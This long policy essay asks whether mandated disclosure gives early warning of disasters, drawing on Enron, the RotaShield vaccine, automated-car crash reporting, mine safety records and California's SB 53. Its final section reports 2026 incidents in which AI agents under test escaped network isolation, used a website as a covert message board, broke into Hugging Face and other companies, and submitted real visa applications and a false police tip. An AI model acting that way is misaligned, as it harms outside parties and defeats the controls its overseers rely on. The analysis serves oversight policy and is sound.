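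The last row shows why a quick second check is so useful, assuming that an inspection detects 90 percent of the real dangers and wrongly condemns 2 percent of the sound companies. Inspecting all 508 companies at half a day each would take one inspector about a year, which is far more reasonable than shutting them all down or ignoring them.

### Files that nobody searches

The example depends on the 5 percent figure for healthy companies, which an inquiry into a disaster usually can't estimate. Suppose investigators examine all 10 companies that had disasters and find the sign in 8 of the files. They could truthfully report that 80 percent of the disasters followed an alarming filing. That would still be true if 80 percent of healthy companies also showed the sign, but the sign would then be worthless as a warning.

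Inquiries are selective because they usually begin after something has gone wrong. A bankruptcy court appointed Valukas to examine Lehman, and no such court examines a solvent bank. The House committee collected a huge archive on the 737 MAX, but Congress has no reason to do the same for an airliner that has never crashed. A large archive will probably contain something embarrassing. If one ordinary document in 50 would look damning after a disaster, a search of 200 has about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one.

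Some of the earlier cases are stronger because they include a comparison. The shipments to the pharmacy in Kermit stand out even when compared with those to four nearby pharmacies. The 85 closest encounters at Reagan National, however, would be easier to judge alongside the same count for other airports with helicopter routes.

Silicon Valley Bank looked unique on the two measures that Rosengren and Comati combined, but they chose those measures after they knew how it had failed. With enough ratios to choose from, an analyst could make almost any bank look unique. William Martin's warning is better evidence because he published it before the failure.

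### Was it all in Enron's filings?

Enron, which filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, is the favourite example of a company whose troubles were publicly visible before it failed. Malcolm Gladwell argued in The New Yorker in 2007 that the problem was mainly too much disclosure for readers to make sense of, not too little. There is good evidence for his view. In September 2000, Jonathan Weil used Enron's filings to report in the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal that the company would have made a loss in the second quarter without unrealized gains, which were profits it had booked on contracts before receiving the cash. The short seller James Chanos read the article, studied the accounts and began betting against the shares that November. He thought Enron was earning less on its capital than the capital cost.

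A note in Enron's annual report for 2000 also disclosed deals with partnerships that one of the company's senior officers ran. A careful reader would wonder whose interests the officer was serving.

The case against treating the note as a warning rests on what it left out. A committee of Enron's board found after the collapse that one group of vehicles had inflated reported earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year, and that the company's disclosures had failed to convey what the deals did. Chanos told Congress that he and his colleagues had read the footnotes repeatedly and could not work out how the deals affected Enron's finances. He was an expert with money at stake, so it is hard to blame ordinary shareholders for not doing better.

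Weil's article also covered other energy traders that used similar accounting, and not all of them went bankrupt. In 1998, business students at Cornell concluded that Enron might be manipulating its earnings and recommended selling. Its shares didn't peak until August 2000, so an investor who took their advice would have seemed wrong for more than two years despite being right about the company.

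Enron's accounts gave readers good grounds to distrust its profits and sell its shares. But they did not disclose the size of the losses in its special-purpose vehicles, so nobody could have calculated from them that the company was close to collapse.

### When hindsight excuses too much

Experiments on hindsight show that people exaggerate how apparent a danger was, but the danger may still have been real. The experiments therefore give less support than they seem to when officials who ignored a warning say that the document looked ordinary at the time. Officials can say this of nearly any document, and they have an obvious interest in blaming hindsight.

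An outcome can also be valid evidence about the earlier risk. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticizes courts for handling such evidence haphazardly. Suppose half a plant's engineers put the yearly chance of a burst tank at 1 percent and the other half put it at 20 percent. If the tank bursts that year, someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should now be about 95 percent sure that the second group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski also raise the possibility of a "foresight bias", in which people underestimate the chance of events that have not happened yet. If so, it was the students at the planning hearing who misjudged the drawbridge risk.

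The cost of acting matters at least as much as the probability of disaster. At the drawbridge, the precaution was worth taking only if the chance of flood exceeded 10 percent, so a modest shift in judgement could reverse the decision. Other precautions are so cheap that no plausible amount of hindsight bias would change the decision. Bert Dunn warned Babcock and Wilcox in writing 412 days before the Three Mile Island accident, and a week later proposed a specific rule for operators. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion. If sending out new instructions had cost $1 million, a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing the accident would have justified it. His colleagues worried that the rule could lead to overfilling the pressurizer, which was a reason to check it quickly, but they left the question unresolved for a year.

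NHTSA could also have tested the explanation in the Wisconsin trooper's 2007 report with some staff time and a few ignition keys. In 2013, controllers at Reagan National asked for a change to one short stretch of helicopter route. The FAA made that change within two months of the collision. Grounding the 737 MAX after the first crash would have been far more expensive, so the FAA's hindsight defence is stronger there, though its own estimate of up to 15 more crashes weakens it.

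### Records that would settle the question

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct what they knew earlier might reduce it. Better records would help investigators more than either approach.

The most useful record is a forecast written down at the time. In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczen ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants. Some of the experiments involved a farmer who skips flood protection and spends the money on her workers' kitchens. Participants thought a flood had been more likely, and the farmer more negligent, if the river then flooded. Asking participants for a probability before they learned the outcome reduced this bias somewhat, as did asking them to consider other outcomes. Giving them an expert's estimate of the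 original risk reduced it most. A supervisor who attaches a probability to each alarming filing would leave later investigators such an estimate.

Writing down a prediction may not change how surprising its author finds the result. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a study of 351 researchers presenting conference posters. Those who had registered their plans in advance found their results no more or less expected than the others did. But a dated forecast lets outsiders check the claim without relying on anyone's memory. The forecast also has to include the companies the forecaster considered safe, or a pessimist could claim credit for every failure.

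The second record is a comparison group, chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome. For a bank, the group could be every bank of similar size in the same year, with the same ratios calculated for each.

Where nobody recorded forecasts at the time, researchers could have analysts reread old filings blind. They might take 200 annual reports, 20 of them from companies that failed within a year, remove the names and dates, and ask experienced analysts to pick the 20 most worrying. Guessing would find about two of the failures. If the analysts found ten, the filings contained a usable warning, though the researchers would still have to adjust for the real base rate, since far fewer than one company in ten fails in a normal year. Enron's filings would be hard to disguise, and today's analysts know about off-balance-sheet vehicles, so they would spot the warning signs more easily than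 readers did in 2001.

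## Required reports that led to action in time

Successful warnings are harder to find than failures because inquiries usually start from disasters. They are also harder to prove, as with the nuclear precursor programme, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. One of the best-documented candidates concerns a vaccine that American infants stopped receiving in 1999.

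### Fifteen reports about a vaccine

RotaShield was the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. According to *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), five of 10,054 vaccinated infants in the trials developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another, compared with one of 4,633 unvaccinated infants. The difference could easily have been chance, but the package insert listed the condition as a possible side effect. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, a review of the evidence, adds that the national Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) had a search term for it.

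Only some reports to VAERS are compulsory. Manufacturers must pass on any adverse event reported to them, while doctors are encouraged to report and parents may. By July 7, 1999, about ten months after the vaccine was licensed, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception. CDC did not separate the reports that the manufacturer, Wyeth, had to file from those that came directly from doctors or parents. Even the compulsory reports began with someone choosing to tell Wyeth, so mandated disclosure can be given only part of the credit for the warning.

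CDC then estimated how many cases would have occurred by chance. Before the vaccine, New York hospitals had admitted 51 infants with intussusception per 100,000 each year. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June 1, and CDC counted the week after each dose:

1,500,000 doses × 1/52 of a year × 51/100,000 ≈ 15 cases

Allowing for uncertainty in the New York rate, CDC expected 14 to 16 cases. There were 11 comparable reports, counting only infants who had their dose before June 1 and fell ill within a week of it, so an agency that acted only when reports exceeded the expected number would not have acted.

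But doctors report only some of the cases they see. If they had reported half, those 11 reports would have represented 22 cases. The expected number was probably too high, because it was based on an average for the whole first year of life. Intussusception is most common at about five to nine months, but the median age of the infants in the reports was three months.

The timing also pointed to the vaccine, since 12 of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine given four days ago than one given two months ago.

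CDC therefore looked for cases in ways that did not depend on anyone suspecting the vaccine. Researchers at the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente searched hospital records in Northern California and found a rate of 314 cases per 100,000 infant-years in the week after a dose, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. (One infant-year is one infant followed for a year.) The rate of 314 was based on a single child. Minnesota's health department found a similar rate, 292, based on three children. After adjusting for age, the Kaiser researchers estimated that the vaccine multiplied the risk by 5.7, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 50.

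On July 16, 1999, CDC advised doctors to temporarily stop using the vaccine, according to its later account, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. This was 319 days after licensing and 237 days after the first of the 15 infants fell ill. CDC had no numerical threshold for acting. It acted because three sources, each inconclusive on its own, agreed, and because pausing vaccination would do little harm. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, and CDC expected more data before then.

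### Whether the withdrawal was right

That autumn and afterwards, a national study that compared infants with and without intussusception confirmed the link to the vaccine. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* gives the usual estimate of one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, with a range from one in 5,000 to one in 12,000. The risk was more than 30 times the normal level three to seven days after the first dose.

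About four million children were born in the United States each year, so vaccinating all of them would have caused roughly 400 extra cases a year. Eight of the 15 infants in the first reports needed surgery, and all 15 recovered. On these figures, the suspension spared a few hundred infants a painful and dangerous illness each year. This estimate of harm averted is unusually firm because researchers measured the risk after the warning.

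Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. According to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, CDC's advisory committee voted on October 22 to stop recommending it. The permanent withdrawal is harder to defend than the July pause, because rotavirus hospitalized about 50,000 American children a year and killed about 20. In trials, the vaccine had prevented 70 to 90 percent of severe cases, so vaccinating every infant might have prevented 35,000 to 45,000 hospital stays a year.

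Withdrawing RotaShield was much easier to defend in the United States than in countries where children with rotavirus often died. Supporters could argue that American hospitals treat diarrhoea well, and that parents might lose trust in all vaccines if doctors knowingly gave healthy infants one that could block the bowel. CDC estimated that rotavirus killed about 600,000 children a year worldwide. Two replacement vaccines were not licensed until 2006, according to *Intussusception among infants in Tanzania*. The withdrawal meant poor countries could not choose to use RotaShield in the meantime, though nobody can say how many lives it would have saved, since they were not yet using it and might not have been able to afford it.

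A narrower remedy, a strict age limit, might also have worked. Simonsen and colleagues argued in 2005 that it could have removed much of the risk, because most of the cases followed a first dose given at three months or later.

The warning improved the next vaccines. Their makers tested each on more than 60,000 infants, as *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* explains. *Childhood Intussusception*, a literature review, reports that later studies in some countries still found one or two extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants. Health authorities kept using those vaccines.

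VAERS had advantages that few of the earlier reporting systems shared. Staff knew before the first dose which illness to look for. They also knew how many doses doctors had given and how often the illness occurred without the vaccine. They could check hospital records within weeks and recommend a pause that was easy to reverse.

### Crash reports from automated cars

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes that happened while a car was driving itself or soon afterwards. The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver keeps watch. Companies had to describe each serious crash in words within a day of learning about it, whereas under the older defect rules carmakers mostly sent quarterly counts.

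NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) calls its crash-reporting order "an early-warning mechanism". No set number of crashes triggers an investigation, so staff have to judge which reports warrant one.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's robotaxis on May 13, 2024. Its *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) cites 22 incidents, some from the required crash reports and others from public sources. The incidents included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, and nobody was hurt. NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates or chains, the earliest on December 4, 2022, 526 days before the investigation began. By December 26, 2024, Waymo had updated the software in its whole fleet. It recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025, a formality because it had already fixed them.

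This looks like a hazard caught while it was still minor, but Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) states that the company had already found the problem and was working on updates when NHTSA started asking about it. Waymo had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since a robotaxi company learns about its own collisions before the regulator does. The investigation may have made Waymo work faster, but there is no good evidence that it prevented an injury.

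The order also led NHTSA to investigate Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras. On June 27, 2024, Tesla reported a fatal crash from 212 days earlier. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that Tesla began work the next day on an update to the software that detects when glare, dust or similar conditions obscure the cameras. NHTSA did not open its investigation until October 17, after four such crash reports. If the first report prompted the update, it did so before NHTSA acted, by making people inside Tesla look at the crash.

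The dates fit that explanation but don't prove it. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes NHTSA had identified. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars. The agency moved the investigation, which covers about 2.4 million vehicles, to a more detailed stage.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation of the same system, over cars that ran red lights. It had six required crash reports, plus 18 complaints and one media report about cars that failed to stop properly at red lights or misread them. The complaints were voluntary and could involve cars that ran a red light without hitting anything, which companies do not have to report under the order.

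### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise filed its report the next day and left out the dragging. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*), employees had tried that morning to show NHTSA a video of the crash, but technical trouble kept the crucial part from playing. They sent the agency a full copy the same day. NHTSA's *Consent Order* shows that Cruise omitted the dragging again in its October 11 follow-up report and first described it in a report on November 3.

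Within a day, NHTSA had video of what happened, but anyone relying on the written reports had to wait a month for the truth. Cruise paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and later a $500,000 criminal fine. California took the strongest early action by withdrawing the company's permission to carry passengers without a driver. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars a month after the crash to update their software. The recall may have prevented another dragging, but it followed a severe injury that had already become a scandal, so it shows little about whether the order worked as an early warning.

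Reports can also arrive too late. In August 2025 NHTSA began checking why Tesla had filed many crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem, according to Claims Journal (2025). NHTSA's visibility investigation separately found that gaps in Tesla's internal data could have led the company to under-report crashes.

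### The order in 2026

NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes. For driverless cars, they also have until the middle of the following month to report many crashes that only damage property. In May 2026 the agency asked the White House budget office to reinstate its approval to collect the reports for another three years. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

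Several people who commented on the request wanted more information in the reports. NHTSA declined to add near misses or the total distance that each company's cars travel, because of the extra work. It also rejected independent verification, partly because checking would delay the reports. Avoiding delay is a good reason to accept a first report unverified, but a weaker reason never to verify a sample afterwards. NHTSA does, however, compare the reports with police records, complaints and news stories.

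Without mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also warns that some cars send crash data to their maker almost immediately, while other makers may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. A company with 50 reports could therefore have safer cars than a company with 10. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential, and that is the part outsiders most need.

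Even so, NHTSA's staff can realistically read the filings they receive. The agency expects about 9,600 a year, or roughly 40 per working day, far fewer than the complaints one employee had to screen in 2014.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

Disclosure can also make companies safer without anyone spotting a warning. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. That July Congress included a mine safety section in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. Mine owners that report to the SEC now have to list each mine's safety citations, penalties and deaths in their financial reports. If an inspector issues an order because of imminent danger, they must also announce it within four business days.

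Anyone could already look up these records on the mine regulator's website, so any effect of the law had to come from putting them in front of investors. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) tested for this effect by comparing mines whose owners report to the SEC with other mines, before and after the law.

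Suppose injuries fell from 100 to 80 at the first group of mines and from 100 to 92 at the second. Without the law, injuries at the first group would probably also have fallen to 92, so the law's estimated effect is the drop from 92 to 80, or 13 percent. The study's actual estimates were a 13 percent fall in injuries, an 11 percent fall in citations and a loss of about 0.9 percent in labour productivity.

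The comparison accounts for trends that affected all mines, but not for pressures that affected only SEC-registered owners. Upper Big Branch belonged to a listed company, Massey Energy, so inspectors and journalists may have watched listed companies more closely after the explosion even without the disclosure law. Mines also report their own injuries and could have started to leave some out. But government inspectors write the citations, which fell by 11 percent, nearly as much as injuries, and productivity also fell, as one would expect if miners were spending more time on safety. The case for prevention is fairly strong, but it concerns ordinary injuries and does not show that the law stopped another explosion.

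### Did the Toxics Release Inventory cut emissions?

The Toxics Release Inventory, the public database of factory emissions, is a more famous success, but the evidence for it is weaker. Releases of the chemicals it originally covered fell by nearly half between 1988 and 2000, according to the factories' reports. The economist James Hamilton found that polluters' share prices fell when the first figures came out in 1989. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their reported emissions more than their competitors did.

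The law lets factories estimate their emissions instead of measuring them, so reported emissions can fall simply because a factory changed its method of estimation. In 2006 de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported cuts did not always come with a similar fall in measured concentrations.

The first digits of the reported amounts also suggest that some factories were guessing or deliberately misreporting. In many sets of naturally varying figures, about 30 percent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not follow this pattern, although the monitor readings did.

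Reporting thresholds can also exaggerate declines in releases. Suppose a factory uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent, releases 4,000 and has to report because it used more than 10,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, releases 3,800 and reports nothing. The database shows a drop of 4,000 pounds, but releases fell by only 200. Bennear (2008) estimated that this effect could explain up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

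That would still leave most of the decline, and some of it was surely real. But Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and because the inventory started everywhere at about the same time, there are no similar factories without it to compare. The mine study had a comparison group, and it could also use citations written by inspectors who had been down the mine.

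## AI disclosure laws and the incidents of 2026

Inspectors wrote the mine citations, so investors did not have to rely on the owners' own accounts. No American law yet provides for inspections of the companies that build the most capable AI models, and officials depend largely on what those companies tell them. California's reporting law, the first of its kind in the United States, took effect in January 2026. That summer, models from several companies broke into other organizations' computers during tests.

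### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers companies that train "frontier models", meaning models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, so there are few filers. They owe four kinds of document:

| Document | When it is due | Who can read it |
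|---|---|---|
| Framework for assessing and controlling catastrophic risk | Reviewed yearly, with changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report on a new model | By the day of release | The public, with some redactions |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | The state, in confidence |
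| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The state, in confidence |

If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The confidential reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a portal described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The public can also use the portal to report incidents. Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer and may pass it on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Everyone else gets an anonymized summary once a year, starting in January 2027.

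SB 53 at least assigns an office to review what companies submit, but it does not define what a review involves or give the office power to inspect a company or demand its logs. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill also set no particular standards for the content of the public disclosures. A company could therefore comply by publishing a framework that gives outsiders very little information. Lying is riskier, because the law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

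### The threshold for an incident

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require that harm has already occurred. Theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts only if it causes death or injury. The same is true of losing control of a model. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. Such a risk must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

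Only the fourth kind resembles a near miss. It covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer does not have to report this if it happened in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

A duty with these thresholds will mostly produce reports about disasters rather than warnings of them. The quarterly summaries could come earlier, since they concern risks rather than injuries. But a company only has to summarize the assessments it has made, and outsiders can't check what it sent.

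### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois's law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers. These audits, which start in 2028, are the closest equivalent in any of these laws to mine inspections.

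The EU's AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules only in August 2026.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got round the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never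 meant to release.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The dates below come from its own account and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board on an internal server, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
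| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload the server, then rebuilds it |
| July 8 | Agents regain access to the internet |
| July 11 | Agents first run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken in |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that the agents were its own |

The people who led the response on July 5 did not know about the message board, although another team had seen an agent use it more than a month earlier. Knowledge of MCAS was similarly scattered within Boeing.

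OpenAI later wrote that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight probably makes the message board look more sinister than it did in May. But the internet access was serious even without hindsight, because OpenAI had sealed off the test environment and an agent that reached the internet had already defeated the main precaution.

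Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Nobody had died or been injured. A lawyer might have argued that the breach fell under the law's fourth category of incident, because the agents did subvert OpenAI's controls, but would also have had to show that the agents used deception and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Newsom's veto of his original bill, SB 1047.

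OpenAI notified the EU of the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not require it to report future ones. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the act covers models that escape from a test.

### How the incidents became public

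More incidents came to light over the following months:

| Incident | When it happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face announced it within days, and OpenAI then identified its models |
| OpenAI agents use a German website as a message board | May | A report published on September 4 |
| OpenAI agents target RubyGems, a software registry | May | Independent researchers published their findings on September 11 |
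| Anthropic models enter three organizations' systems during tests | Before August | Anthropic disclosed it, starting on July 30 |
| An Anthropic model sends unwanted code to a real software project | July | The UK AI Security Institute, which was running the test |
| An Anthropic model files 20 incomplete visa applications | May and August | Anthropic told the government and disclosed it in October |
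| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic found it in late September and told the police in early October |
| A Meta model enters another company's systems | Before late August | Meta confirmed it in August |
| A Google model enters three companies' systems | Before October | Google confirmed it in September |

CNN reported the Meta case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

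GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, concludes that the public had learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, the AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. Reporting laws therefore contributed almost nothing to public knowledge. The break-in at Hugging Face became public fastest because the company noticed it. The incidents on the German website and at RubyGems took about four months to become public.

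OpenAI's notice to the EU is the clearest contribution from a mandate, but the record of what OpenAI reported is patchy. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems. OpenAI says that its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the incident involving the German website. Euractiv wrote that it had not, while The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The spokesperson may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

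Mandates may also have helped indirectly, because a company that expects questions from a regulator has more reason to disclose incidents before it is asked. In early September the Commission warned developers to take incident reporting seriously, and in the middle of the month OpenAI disclosed more cases and a new internal process for reporting them faster. But outside researchers had already embarrassed the company. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI admitting, after one of their findings, that standards for sharing such incidents were overdue. The researchers' findings are at least as likely as the Commission's warning to have prompted OpenAI's actions in mid-September.

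Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own break-ins within weeks of OpenAI's announcement. The timing suggests that OpenAI's voluntary disclosure prompted them to search their records or publish what they had already found, which a confidential report to California would not have done.

### Six questions about Hugging Face

California's duty to report did not cover the incident, so the answer to the first of the six questions was no. Lowering the threshold would not have been enough by itself, because the report would also have had to arrive in time.

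Suppose the law had required a report whenever a model under test reached the internet without permission. If the 15-day deadline had run from May 26, the date of the first unintended access in OpenAI's timeline, the report would have been due on June 10, 31 days before the agents ran code at Hugging Face. If it had run from the alert on June 27, the report would have been due on July 12, one day after they did. New York's 72-hour deadline would have made that second report due on June 30. A shorter deadline helps, but much depends on which employee's discovery the deadline is counted from.

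The second question, whether the filer knew, is hard to answer for the same reason. Some employees knew that agents had reached the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the agents had been doing. A law that counts time from the day a company "discovers" an incident works badly if discovery requires someone senior to understand it.

OpenAI's public account was detailed and included facts that embarrassed it. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day. That is a much better record of disclosure than Lehman's or Boeing's, though OpenAI published its account after the breach, when it had little left to hide.

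EU officials seem to have read what they received. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, states that the AI Office judged the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Officials disclosed the requests on October 14, three months after the break-in. The requests answer the fourth question fairly well but the fifth only in part, because asking for information is the mildest use of an enforcement power.

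California could do less because SB 53 provides for fines but not for an order to stop a test. Alabama's attorney general used an older power to subpoena OpenAI in August, according to Axios.

For the sixth question, the lead time is zero under the strict rule for dating a warning, because no outsider had a report to read before July 11. The first sign inside OpenAI came more than six weeks before that, which would have been plenty of time to stop the test.

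Even a timely report might not have alarmed anyone. It would have described agents leaving notes on a server that stores software packages. OpenAI's on-call staff had looked at similar activity in the live system and let the test run, and a state official would have had only a short description to judge from.

### Anthropic's share-offering document

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, so it had to list its risks for investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had 38 pages of them in a filing of more than 250. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, about four and a half times the length of Meta's when it went public.

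The content is unusual too. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models are becoming harder to monitor, and that their abilities may grow faster than the company can develop safeguards. It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information.

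Mills calls this unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He says the document mentions existential risk only briefly, treats misbehaving models mostly as an ordinary business problem, and plays down the danger so that Anthropic can look like a normal company. They may both be right, since a few startling sentences are easy to miss in 93 pages.

Studies of annual reports suggest that specific details and changes from year to year matter more than length. The filing describes the four models' conduct in specific terms, but Anthropic had been publishing accounts of such incidents since July, so the filing gave investors no earlier warning. As a first filing, it also has no earlier version to compare it with, and it may be most useful as a baseline. For example, a change from "could" to "has" next year in a sentence about models evading oversight would deserve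 attention.

The filing also reassures investors that Anthropic found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This is useful, but a model can do serious damage while pursuing its assigned task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, judged the conduct misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems around them were real.

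Market discipline is a weak safeguard here even if investors read every page. A shareholder can lose only the money invested, while the worst outcomes on Anthropic's list would mainly harm other people. Mills points out that Anthropic's success depends on having the most capable models, so shareholders may press for speed at least as hard as for caution.

### The federal response

No federal law specifically requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that other laws cover some cases. All 50 states require companies to notify people about certain leaks of personal data. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. These rules are better suited to a company that has been hacked than to one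 whose model hacked someone else. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to publish anything if no data leaked and investors lost nothing.

In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. It also reports that the next day, the standards agency NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing.

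Unlike SB 53, the guidance distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system, from what it calls control incidents, which originate with the AI. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. This counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. If an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, that is not primarily a control incident.

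Under this definition, the agents' unauthorized internet access in May, seven weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, would probably have qualified. The visa applications probably would have too, although they involved no hacking. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice form, and when that failed to load, the model submitted the real one on a State Department website.

The guidance also defines near misses as events that did not become incidents but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, and it offers channels for reporting them. It recommends that developers preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter, find root causes and strengthen controls before they restart a system. All of this would have helped in May, but the guidance is voluntary, and the companies with the weakest controls are the most likely to ignore it. By early December, Congress had not passed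 any of the bills that would set binding rules, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### OpenAI's proposal for SB 53

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation as well as after release. OpenAI would define such an incident as conduct that could bypass an outside organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

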